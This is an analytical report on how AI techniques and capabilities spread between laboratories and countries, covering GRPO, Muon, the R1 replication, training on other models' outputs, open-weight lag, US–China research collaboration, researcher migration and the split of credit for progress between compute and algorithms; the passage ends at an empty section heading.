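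A year later, OpenAI released its first GPT, a Transformer that continues text. Google released the weights of its own language model, BERT, in late 2018, and Baidu in Beijing followed with a related model, ERNIE, in 2019. The Transformer design was cheap to copy, but getting the most from it required large, expensive training runs. Epoch AI estimates that it made large runs 10 to 50 times more efficient but helped small ones much less. OpenAI was the first to scale it up to 175 billion parameters, with GPT-3 in 2020.

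Google's paper therefore helped a competitor overtake Google, at least for a while. But OpenAI also published its scaling laws in 2020, and DeepMind, which Google owned, corrected them and used the new version to design Chinchilla.

### DeepSeek's GRPO and latent attention

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in February 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO normally trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem, which saves the memory and computation the second network would use.

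Other laboratories soon modified GRPO, which was itself a Chinese modification of an American method. In June 2025, MiniMax, in Shanghai, published a version that changed how the training program limits each update. That October, Khatri and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta or American universities, compared MiniMax's version with alternatives and chose it for their ScaleRL recipe, bringing the modified method back to the United States.

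DeepSeek introduced its attention method, multi-head latent attention, in May 2024. As a Transformer generates text, it keeps numbers in memory for every earlier token, and for long texts this memory can limit how many users a chip can serve. Latent attention stores a compressed version of these numbers and reconstructs them as needed. DeepSeek reported that this cut the memory by 93% compared with its previous large model. Developers usually have to choose an attention method before pretraining, so they generally can't adopt a new one until their next model.

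Moonshot AI in Beijing used latent attention in Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Mistral in Paris used it in Mistral Large 3 that December. By early 2026 the method was familiar enough that Raschka's survey of ten new designs, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), listed it among standard technical topics and referred readers elsewhere for background.

### Muon, from speedruns to trillion-parameter models

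Muon is an optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how to change the weights. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher in the United States, developed it with a few collaborators in autumn 2024 while working on NanoGPT speedruns. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. If *G* is the proposed change to a matrix, it can be broken down as

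G = UΣVᵀ,

where *U* and *V* contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the change in each direction. Muon replaces *G* with approximately UVᵀ. This keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, so a few dominant directions no longer drown out the rest.

The speedruns showed only that Muon worked for small models. Jianlin Su analysed it in a blog post in 2024, and in February 2025 he and his colleagues at Moonshot published a version for larger models. *MuonAll* (2025) describes their two changes: a steady pull of the weights towards zero, which AdamW already had, and a correction to the size of the updates for different matrices. The Moonshot team trained a 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, on 5.7 trillion tokens and released it with checkpoints from partway through training.

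Another problem at larger scale was that some of the numbers inside the attention mechanism grew out of control. Less than a year after the speedruns, Moonshot had capped these numbers and used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

Muon also adds computation, because it has to equalise the strengths at every step. *Dion* (2025) cites an estimate of only 0.5% extra computation for a model with 405 billion parameters. But the estimate assumes that no two chips repeat the same work, and the software available at the time couldn't avoid that repetition.

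American developers later tested the improved method on their own designs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on two of NVIDIA's Nemotron designs, with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Muon's advantage grew when each update used more text, but AdamW still worked better for one type of layer. The largest run used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a twelfth of Chinchilla's compute, so the tests don't show how Muon performs in the largest American models.

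### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It published charts showing that accuracy rose with compute, but kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model that November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview came out, it released R1 with its weights and a description of its training.

OpenAI's announcement had already shown other laboratories that reinforcement learning could produce long, useful chains of reasoning. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where one runner's success showed others that the effort could pay off. DeepSeek also had GRPO and a strong base model, so most of the work was already done. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and o1 about ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

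Anthropic may have been faster still. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that the company reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. All these intervals understate OpenAI's research lead, because it had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

Matching OpenAI's results took DeepSeek longer than reproducing the approach. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined several reasoning benchmarks into one score, on which DeepSeek's R1 began 12.1 points behind. DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

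### What DeepSeek-V3's training figure leaves out

R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, attracted attention for its low cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished pretraining in less than two months.

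These numbers are plausible, though some people doubted them. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That requires each chip to average about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an ordinary rate for such hardware. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently predicts about 2.5 million hours.

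*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite taking 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on faster H100 chips. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, so its training took about 11.5 times as many operations, which accounts for the whole elevenfold difference in hours. DeepSeek saved compute mainly by activating only a small part of a large network for each token, a technique that Google researchers had developed for language models in 2017.

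The 2.788 million hours cover only the successful run. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its experiments with design, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of preparing the text, and the compute used to train the R1-type model whose outputs V3 learned from. A newcomer with $5.6 million could have repeated the run only if it already had DeepSeek's data, code and settings.

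### Training on another model's outputs

A laboratory can also copy some of a model's abilities without knowing how its developer produced them. DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1 by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen then solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 47.0% after reinforcement learning alone. Much smaller models learn less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

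The owner of a stronger model may not have agreed to let others train on its outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the smaller models it trained on R1's outputs. American AI companies want Washington to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

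Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but not eliminate it. A model trained this way may do well on familiar benchmarks but lack the stronger model's wider knowledge. Agents also need to learn from their own mistakes, so a company that is behind still has to build environments and pay for reinforcement learning. A leading company can also withhold its best model, which keeps others from training on its outputs.

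### How far open-weight models trail

The delay between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability roughly measures how quickly capabilities spread. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

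In cybersecurity the lag looks twice as long. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry examined GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart place that score between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

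Much of the difference between the two estimates could come from timing. The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model, and Epoch AI published its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. Moonshot had planned to release the weights of the previous version, Kimi K3, at the end of July, and that model was 95 days behind when they came out. If Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model in mid-October, the general lag was also nearly six months by then.

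Cybersecurity also has its own reasons for a longer lag between open and closed models. Closed models made unusually large gains there in April 2026. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so its strong general score doesn't carry over fully to hacking. Open models also lag further on long tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cybersecurity tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps, although there were few of these longer tests.

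The choice of benchmark matters in other subjects too. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on those with private questions. Developers of open models may be tuning them to public tests, or training them on text that contains the answers. The table also includes two earlier general estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
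|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | about 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

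Cloutier and colleagues see a clear trend towards open models catching up faster. They find that open models took 4.8 to 6 months to match the first leading agent models, compared with 8.5 months for the first reasoning model. The trend is based on few cases and depends on which models count as the first. Kimi K3 also scores above Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their own daily work.

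These figures don't directly measure spread between countries, because some open-weight models are American. Amazon's Ergo, for example, was 175 days behind when its weights came out. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### Whether leaders or followers gain more

A published method doesn't close a gap in compute if everyone adopts it. If one laboratory has ten times as much compute as another and a new method doubles the efficiency of both, the first still has ten times as much effective compute. The gap widens if the method's benefit grows with scale. The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the older LSTM grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, so the larger laboratory would end up with about 24 times as much effective compute as the smaller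 one, measured against the LSTM.

Followers can still save more time than leaders, because they don't have to search for a method and can concentrate on approaches that have already worked. A leader gains something new only when another laboratory finds a method first, as OpenAI did with the Transformer. DeepSeek's methods also gave larger American companies something to copy. But Epoch AI notes that companies with abundant computing power produced most of the best-known advances, including reasoning models and scaling laws, which suggests that more ideas flow from leaders to followers than the other way.

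*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that improvements common to all developers raised effective compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, while the training compute of the best-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high, since it implies a training run several times larger than any Epoch AI knows of, but even a tenth of it would far exceed 7.5. Shared methods mattered much more for small models reaching a modest score, where developers can use better methods in place of compute.

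The study found a similar pattern on a second benchmark, made up of mathematics problems. Its method can't distinguish between developers who learned a shared technique from a paper and those who found it independently. The results suggest that the spread of techniques helps followers more than it speeds up the leaders, but the study would miss a rare idea that changes what the leaders do next. Without Google's 2017 paper, for example, OpenAI might have built GPT-3 later or with a worse design.

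### Less publishing, continued borrowing

Leading laboratories now reveal much less than Google did in 2017. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, its training compute and how the company built its dataset. Magic publishes its efficiency results but describes the tens of changes behind them only in general terms. In China, Alibaba releases many open models but has kept its best ones closed.

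Companies that stop publishing their research can still learn from what others publish. Magic trains its models in secret but tests ideas with the public speedruns where the Muon optimizer began. OpenAI hired Jordan, Muon's inventor. By September 2026, Muon was increasingly common in pretraining, according to *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026). Evidence of what the leading closed laboratories have borrowed is mostly indirect because they keep their training recipes secret.

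Secrecy has not obviously increased the general lag, which was about three months in both October 2025 and December 2026. A competitor can learn a lot from using a model, training on its outputs or knowing that a result is possible. Some advantages are harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) points to reinforcement learning on live feedback from users, which requires a popular product as well as a method. The lag also covers only models the public can use, so it would stay at three months even if the leading laboratories were keeping much stronger models to themselves for longer.

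## What working across borders adds to AI research

Researchers in different countries can share papers and model weights without meeting, but they rarely publish some of what they know, such as which versions of a method failed. They carry that knowledge with them when they move or join a shared project, so international ties might speed up research more than publishing alone does. The size of this effect is hard to measure because researchers with many foreign ties are often already the most successful ones.

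### How much AI research is international

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) counts papers with authors in more than one country at 13 leading AI conferences. In 2020–2024, they made up 40% of papers in computer vision, 38% in web search and information retrieval, and 31% in language processing, up from 11% in the early 2000s. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, found that 37% of American AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 had foreign co-authors. For all of science and engineering, the worldwide share was nearly 23% in 2022, according to Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023).

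In machine learning, by contrast, the share of papers with international co-authors fell sharply after 2019. The researchers suspect worsening relations between the United States and China, but missing data could also explain the drop. They took their papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue, where a joint paper can look domestic if one author's affiliation is missing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same catalogue, could not assign a country to 39% of AI papers from 2024.

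The same study also measures the share of author pairs who work in different countries, which peaked in most subfields in 2010–2014. The share then fell, partly because teams grew. One foreign co-author makes 40% of the pairs international in a team of five, but only 20% in a team of ten.

### Joint work by the United States and China

American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). But both countries publish so much that they would write many joint papers even if researchers chose foreign partners at random. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) used almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to estimate how many, randomising each country's partners while keeping its total foreign collaboration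 roughly the same. The actual number of US–Chinese papers rose after 2000 but was increasingly below this estimate. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern.

Their data end in 2021, when the number of joint US–Chinese papers across all fields fell by 5%. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks emerging technology, found no such fall in AI. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover the later years with 1.4 million publications. They find that international AI collaboration peaked in 2017–2021 and call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation".

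Knight, in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, found that 141 of the papers at the 2025 conference, or 2.7%, involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories. The year before, it was 134 of 4,497, or 3.0%, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

The share of a country's papers with foreign co-authors can fall without researchers breaking off contact. In 2018, 26.6% of China's papers in all fields, about 110,000, had foreign co-authors. By 2023 the share had dropped by 7.2%, Scientific American reports, while China's total output had grown to 759,000 papers. If the drop is in percentage points, China still published about 147,000 joint papers in 2023, a third more than in 2018. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes a related argument. The share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields it examines, by 2.7 points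 in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Rules aimed at sensitive technology are unlikely to affect psychology most, so much of the fall probably comes from the growth of research inside China.

Other countries may keep some knowledge moving between the United States and China. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have drawn closer to both, while Britain and Germany have drawn closer to the United States and away from China.

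### Citations to joint papers

In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), AlShebli, Memon and colleagues analysed 5.4 million AI papers published from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. To measure impact, they compared the citations US–Chinese papers received in their first two years with those of papers that had no co-author from the other country but matched in year, institution and team size.

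Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than the papers they were matched with throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no advantage in the first decade but a significant one in the last five years, so the abstract's claim that the two countries have "always" been more impactful together is too strong. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science. Chinese-led papers did even better with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than with American ones, so the advantage wasn't specific to this pair of countries.

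Matching papers by institution does not remove selection bias, because strong researchers may collaborate abroad more than their colleagues do. Suppose that at one university, strong researchers get 20 citations per paper and everyone else gets 10, whoever their co-authors are. If the strong researchers write 60% of the international papers and 30% of the rest, the international papers will average 16 citations and the rest 13, a 23% advantage that collaboration did not cause.

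AlShebli and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing papers with the same last author, and the advantage remained, especially in recent years. This comparison accounts for differences between lab heads but not between their projects. A professor may work with foreign partners only on her most promising ideas, or a foreign partner may bring money and chips that would have helped just as much coming from a domestic source.

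A foreign co-author can also bring readers. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that American researchers show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work, so an American co-author may simply get a Chinese group noticed more. To test whether loyalty to one's own country explains the result, AlShebli and colleagues left out citations from the lead author's country. For a Chinese-led paper, though, that test still counts American citations, which are the ones an American co-author would attract.

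Joint papers also get into the top five AI conferences at higher rates, where reviewers don't see the authors' names. This is better evidence of quality, but not conclusive, because many authors post their papers publicly under their names during review.

Even a real gain in citations may not mean that AI models have become more capable. Surveys and benchmarks can be cited thousands of times without improving any model, and training methods that companies keep secret aren't cited at all. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, but only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 came from industry alone.

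### What happened when ties broke

A sudden break in contact is better evidence of cause because individual researchers didn't choose it. The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Researchers who studied this break explain on VoxEU that a boycott of Central scientists continued after the fighting ended.

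In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists who had relied on leading research from home. The First World War disrupted both groups, so a larger decline in the first was probably due to the loss of foreign ideas. Iaria and colleagues found that the first group introduced fewer new scientific terms, that fewer of those terms later appeared in patents, and that the group produced far less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%.

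This applies only partly to AI. Scientists in 1914 lost access to recent foreign research, whereas researchers in Beijing and San Francisco can read each other's papers the day they appear, and still could if joint projects ended. Secrecy at the leading AI companies is a closer parallel because it keeps some of the best work from everyone outside. If the top 1% of research matters as much now as it did then, this secrecy could harm research even while most papers stay public.

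Tension between the United States and China offers a more recent test. From 2018 to 2022 the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that led to investigations of many scientists with Chinese ties. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues in 2009–2013, and matched them with 13,685 whose foreign co-authors all came from countries other than China.

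| Outcome after the tensions began | Scientists with Chinese co-authors |
|---|---|
| US federal funding | 17.5% lower than in the comparison group |
| Funding from all sources | 10.8% lower (borderline statistical significance) |
| Had stopped publishing by the end of 2021 | 8%, compared with 5% |
| Research topics | Larger shifts away from earlier work |
| Citation impact | Sustained decline |

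Scientists who stopped publishing came disproportionately from fields such as engineering and computing, and 64% of them were of Asian descent, compared with 56% of the whole group. Changing topic protected the funding of some scientists, but not of those who were junior, of Asian descent or in the most sensitive fields.

These are the harms of political pressure on people with foreign ties, and they may be larger or smaller than the value of the ties themselves. In AI, universities would bear most of the funding losses, because the leading companies pay for their own research. Some AI researchers who stopped publishing may have joined a company that keeps its work private.

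*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research. It concludes that scientific output and collaboration can be very sensitive to political pressure. The study covers only the short run, and life scientists depend on public grants much more than AI companies do.

### Where leading researchers trained and now work

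American AI research relies heavily on people who studied elsewhere. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, 59% of whom worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. Of those at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe.

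The sample included 100 people who had studied in China and worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Only about 2% left each year, but a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

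Fewer new researchers seem to be moving to the United States. By the 2022 conference, Chinese institutions' share of authors had risen to 28% and American institutions' share had fallen to 42%. Researchers educated in China made up nearly half of the sample, and more of them were choosing to stay there. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation at the 2025 conference, ahead of Google.

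The decline extends beyond researchers from China. In Stanford HAI's data, which cover talent outside China, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. A delay in the records, which identify people by their published work, could explain part of the latest drop. The country still gains more people than it loses, by an average of 26 in 2025, down from 325 in 2022. If those are monthly figures, migration now adds about 0.1% a year to an American total of 220,000, compared with almost 2% at the peak.

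Less migration probably means fewer joint papers later. AlShebli and colleagues found that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China had American co-authors on 54% of their later papers, compared with 3% for similar scientists who had not made that move. Those who had moved from China to the United States had Chinese co-authors on 42% of their later papers, compared with 1.5% for similar scientists who had not. Over a decade, the share fell from 57% to 36% among those who went to China but grew slightly among those who went to the United States.

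Shared institutions can provide some of the same contact without anyone emigrating. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015, four researchers at the laboratory introduced residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network. Google's Transformer used them two years later. This is clearer evidence of a contribution to AI capabilities than any citation count, though the same researchers might have had the idea at a Chinese university.

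AlShebli, Cheng and colleagues (2022) find in *Beijing’s central role in global artificial intelligence research* that Beijing did more to link East and West than all other cities combined. They counted citations, collaborations and researchers' moves between cities, using data that end in 2019, before much of the recent strain between East and West.

### What losing researchers would cost

A country that loses a fifth of its AI researchers should lose less than a fifth of its progress. Some people work on the same ideas as others, and those who remain have more chips each. The usual way to express this is

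research output ∝ (number of researchers)^λ,

where λ is below 1 if returns diminish. With λ at 0.5, losing a fifth of the researchers leaves 0.8^0.5, or 89%, of the output, a loss of about 11%. The table gives other cases, with everything else held constant.

| λ | 3.5% of researchers leave | 20% leave | 50% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9% less output | 5% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 11% | 29% |
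| 0.75 | 2.6% | 15% | 41% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 20% | 50% |

The first column roughly matches the share of leading researchers in the sample that the United States lost. Chinese-educated researchers made up 27% of those at American institutions, and 13% of that group left. Under Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of 0.55 for λ at AI laboratories, losing a fifth of researchers would reduce research output by 11.5%.

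Returns to research also diminish over time, because the easier discoveries come first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI follows the same course, a country that stops attracting researchers would fall behind gradually.

The formula treats all researchers as equal, which understates the loss if the best ones leave. It also describes only one country. When a researcher moves from California to Beijing, the world loses output only if she is less productive there or if fewer people can use her results. In the extreme case, if the world's researchers split into two equal groups that shared nothing and repeated each other's work, each group would progress at 71% of the combined pace, assuming λ is 0.5. The real loss should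 be much smaller as long as both groups can still use each other's papers and open-weight models.

Suppose an international joint paper is worth 1.5 domestic ones, which is a generous guess, and researchers replace every joint paper with a domestic one. Ending US–Chinese collaboration at NeurIPS would then reduce the conference's total value by about 1.3%, because so few of its papers are US–Chinese collaborations. Ending all international collaboration in computer vision, where it accounts for 40% of papers, would reduce the total value of the field's papers by about 17%. Either figure could be far too low if a few joint papers are exceptionally valuable.

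### Visas, security rules and too many papers to check

Since 2018, Chinese students and researchers have faced long delays in renewing US visas, along with talk of a complete ban on Chinese students. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Some Chinese engineers and researchers described customs officers searching their electronic devices or those of people they knew. Travel is also harder because there are fewer flights. In late 2025, the number of daily flights between the US and China was still less than 30% of what it was before the pandemic.

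Security rules can also push researchers out of a field. Li and colleagues cite Gang Chen, an MIT professor who moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. China has discouraged exchange too. In 2020 its science ministry began encouraging scholars to publish in domestic journals and gave less weight to international ones.

Another barrier, which has little to do with politics, is the limited number of papers that arXiv's moderators can check. Researchers everywhere use this free server to share AI papers before peer review. It began to require an English version of every paper, partly because moderators can't judge work in languages they can't read. Physics Today reported that submissions averaged about 24,000 a month at the time. By September 2026 the monthly number had reached 40,363. AI makes papers much quicker to write, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance.

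The server has responded with restrictions. It now expects computer-science review articles and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere, according to The Decoder. Since July 2026, authors who submit unchecked AI text, such as references to papers that don't exist, have risked a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports. On 1 October the server limited each submitter to two papers a month, and in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* it called this limit a stopgap.

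The cap applies to whoever submits the paper, so a large team could share its submissions among several members, while a researcher working alone could not. It could therefore restrict people outside the big laboratories most, and they also have fewer other ways to get noticed abroad. The cap has not yet reduced submissions, which rose again in October to a record 42,152, according to *Times Higher Education*.

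## How much of recent progress each input explains

The usual way to divide credit between computing power and better methods is to compare how fast each has grown. Logarithms turn effective compute, the product of the two, into a sum, and each input's share is its part of the sum:

compute's share = ln c / (ln c + ln s),

where *c* is the yearly growth factor of training compute and *s* is that of software efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the logarithms are 1.61 and 1.10, so compute gets 59% of the credit.

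| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in software efficiency per year | Compute's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2× | 70% | 30% |
| 5× | 3× | 59% | 41% |
| 5× | 6× | 47% | 53% |
| 5× | 10× | 41% | 59% |
| 5× | 50× | 29% | 71% |
| 2× | 6× | 28% | 72% |

If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, compute and software contribute about equally to progress. Epoch AI's newsletter essay gives a best guess of tenfold, which would make software's share larger, but its 80% range of 2 to 50 means compute's share could be anywhere from 70% to 29%. Uncertainty about compute growth matters much less. If compute grows four to six times a year and efficiency improves sixfold, compute's share is between 44% and 50%.

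Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an older study of image recognition, also divides the gains almost evenly between compute and algorithms, with about 45% from each and 10% from more data. A forum essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, offers a guess that larger training runs and spending on data together account for only about 20% to 40% of overall AI progress.

### What the sum leaves out

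The calculation includes only the compute used in the final training run, not the compute developers use for experiments, so it counts whatever those experiments discover as software progress. Under Tadepalli's formula, halving a laboratory's R&D compute would slow its research to 73% of its former pace. An efficiency gain of sixfold a year would then fall to about 3.7-fold.

Methods that work better at large scale cause a similar problem, because the sum attributes their gains entirely to software even when those gains also required larger training runs. Suppose a sixfold yearly software gain includes a factor of 1.9 that appeared only because training runs grew fivefold, as it would for a method that depends on scale as strongly as the Transformer does. Moving that factor to compute raises compute's share from 47% to 66%.

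Reinforcement learning also makes progress harder to attribute because outsiders rarely know how much compute it used. If a developer doubles its training compute by adding reinforcement learning, and an analyst counts only pretraining compute, the resulting improvement looks like a gain in software efficiency. The same happens when a model scores higher because it computes for longer on each question.

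These omissions all make software look more important than it is. Overestimates of training compute, which are common for closed models, have the opposite effect.

### The case for compute

Matthias Mertens and two colleagues at MIT found that compute played a much larger role. Their paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, to its training compute, release period and developer, and treated the remainder as specific to the model. They converted the scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the score after a correction for guessing. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

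The best model they studied from the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best from the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute. The gain between the two models was 2.5 in log-odds. By their account, compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Methods shared by all developers added 0.7 and the developer's own methods added 0.3, while factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3.

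Compute explained much less of the difference between ordinary models, about 32% across the full sample. Most of the 809 models are versions of 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues assigned the same training compute to all versions of a base model, so compute can't explain why one version performs better than another.

The result for the best models depends heavily on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That estimate is hard to believe because Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, puts the highest estimate for any notable model at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a year and a half later. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the unexplained loss would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5.

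Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such outside estimates and still found that compute mattered most. In this version, DeepSeek-V3 was the best model, and compute explained 1.5 points of its 1.8-point lead over Llama 2. But their estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, appears to count all the model's parameters instead of only the active ones, which would make it about 18 times too high. With the lower estimate and the same gain per tenfold increase in compute, compute would explain only about 0.5 of the 1.8 points, and methods would explain most of the lead.

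Extra compute also seems to have improved performance less among large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, compute explains 68% of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, even with the improbable estimate for GPT-4.5. Compute may well have been the largest single cause of that gain, but these problems make 80–90% too high as a general estimate for leading models.

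### The case for algorithms

Kaplan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in December 2026. According to 机器之心, he writes that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

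His main evidence is that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that figure. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the models weren't getting a large amount of uncounted training after pretraining. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the Mythos and Fable models may have exceeded the figure. Those possible exceptions matter because Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on Epoch AI's index.

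Models can improve without better pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their scores on the company's version of the index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5, a rate of about 16 points a year. Some of that gain may come from more compute for post-training and for longer answers rather than from better algorithms.

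Outsiders can't check Kaplan's conclusion with the log-share formula, because Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of each model. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, because it argues that training compute is a poor guide to a model's capabilities and, since June 2026, has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How both findings can hold

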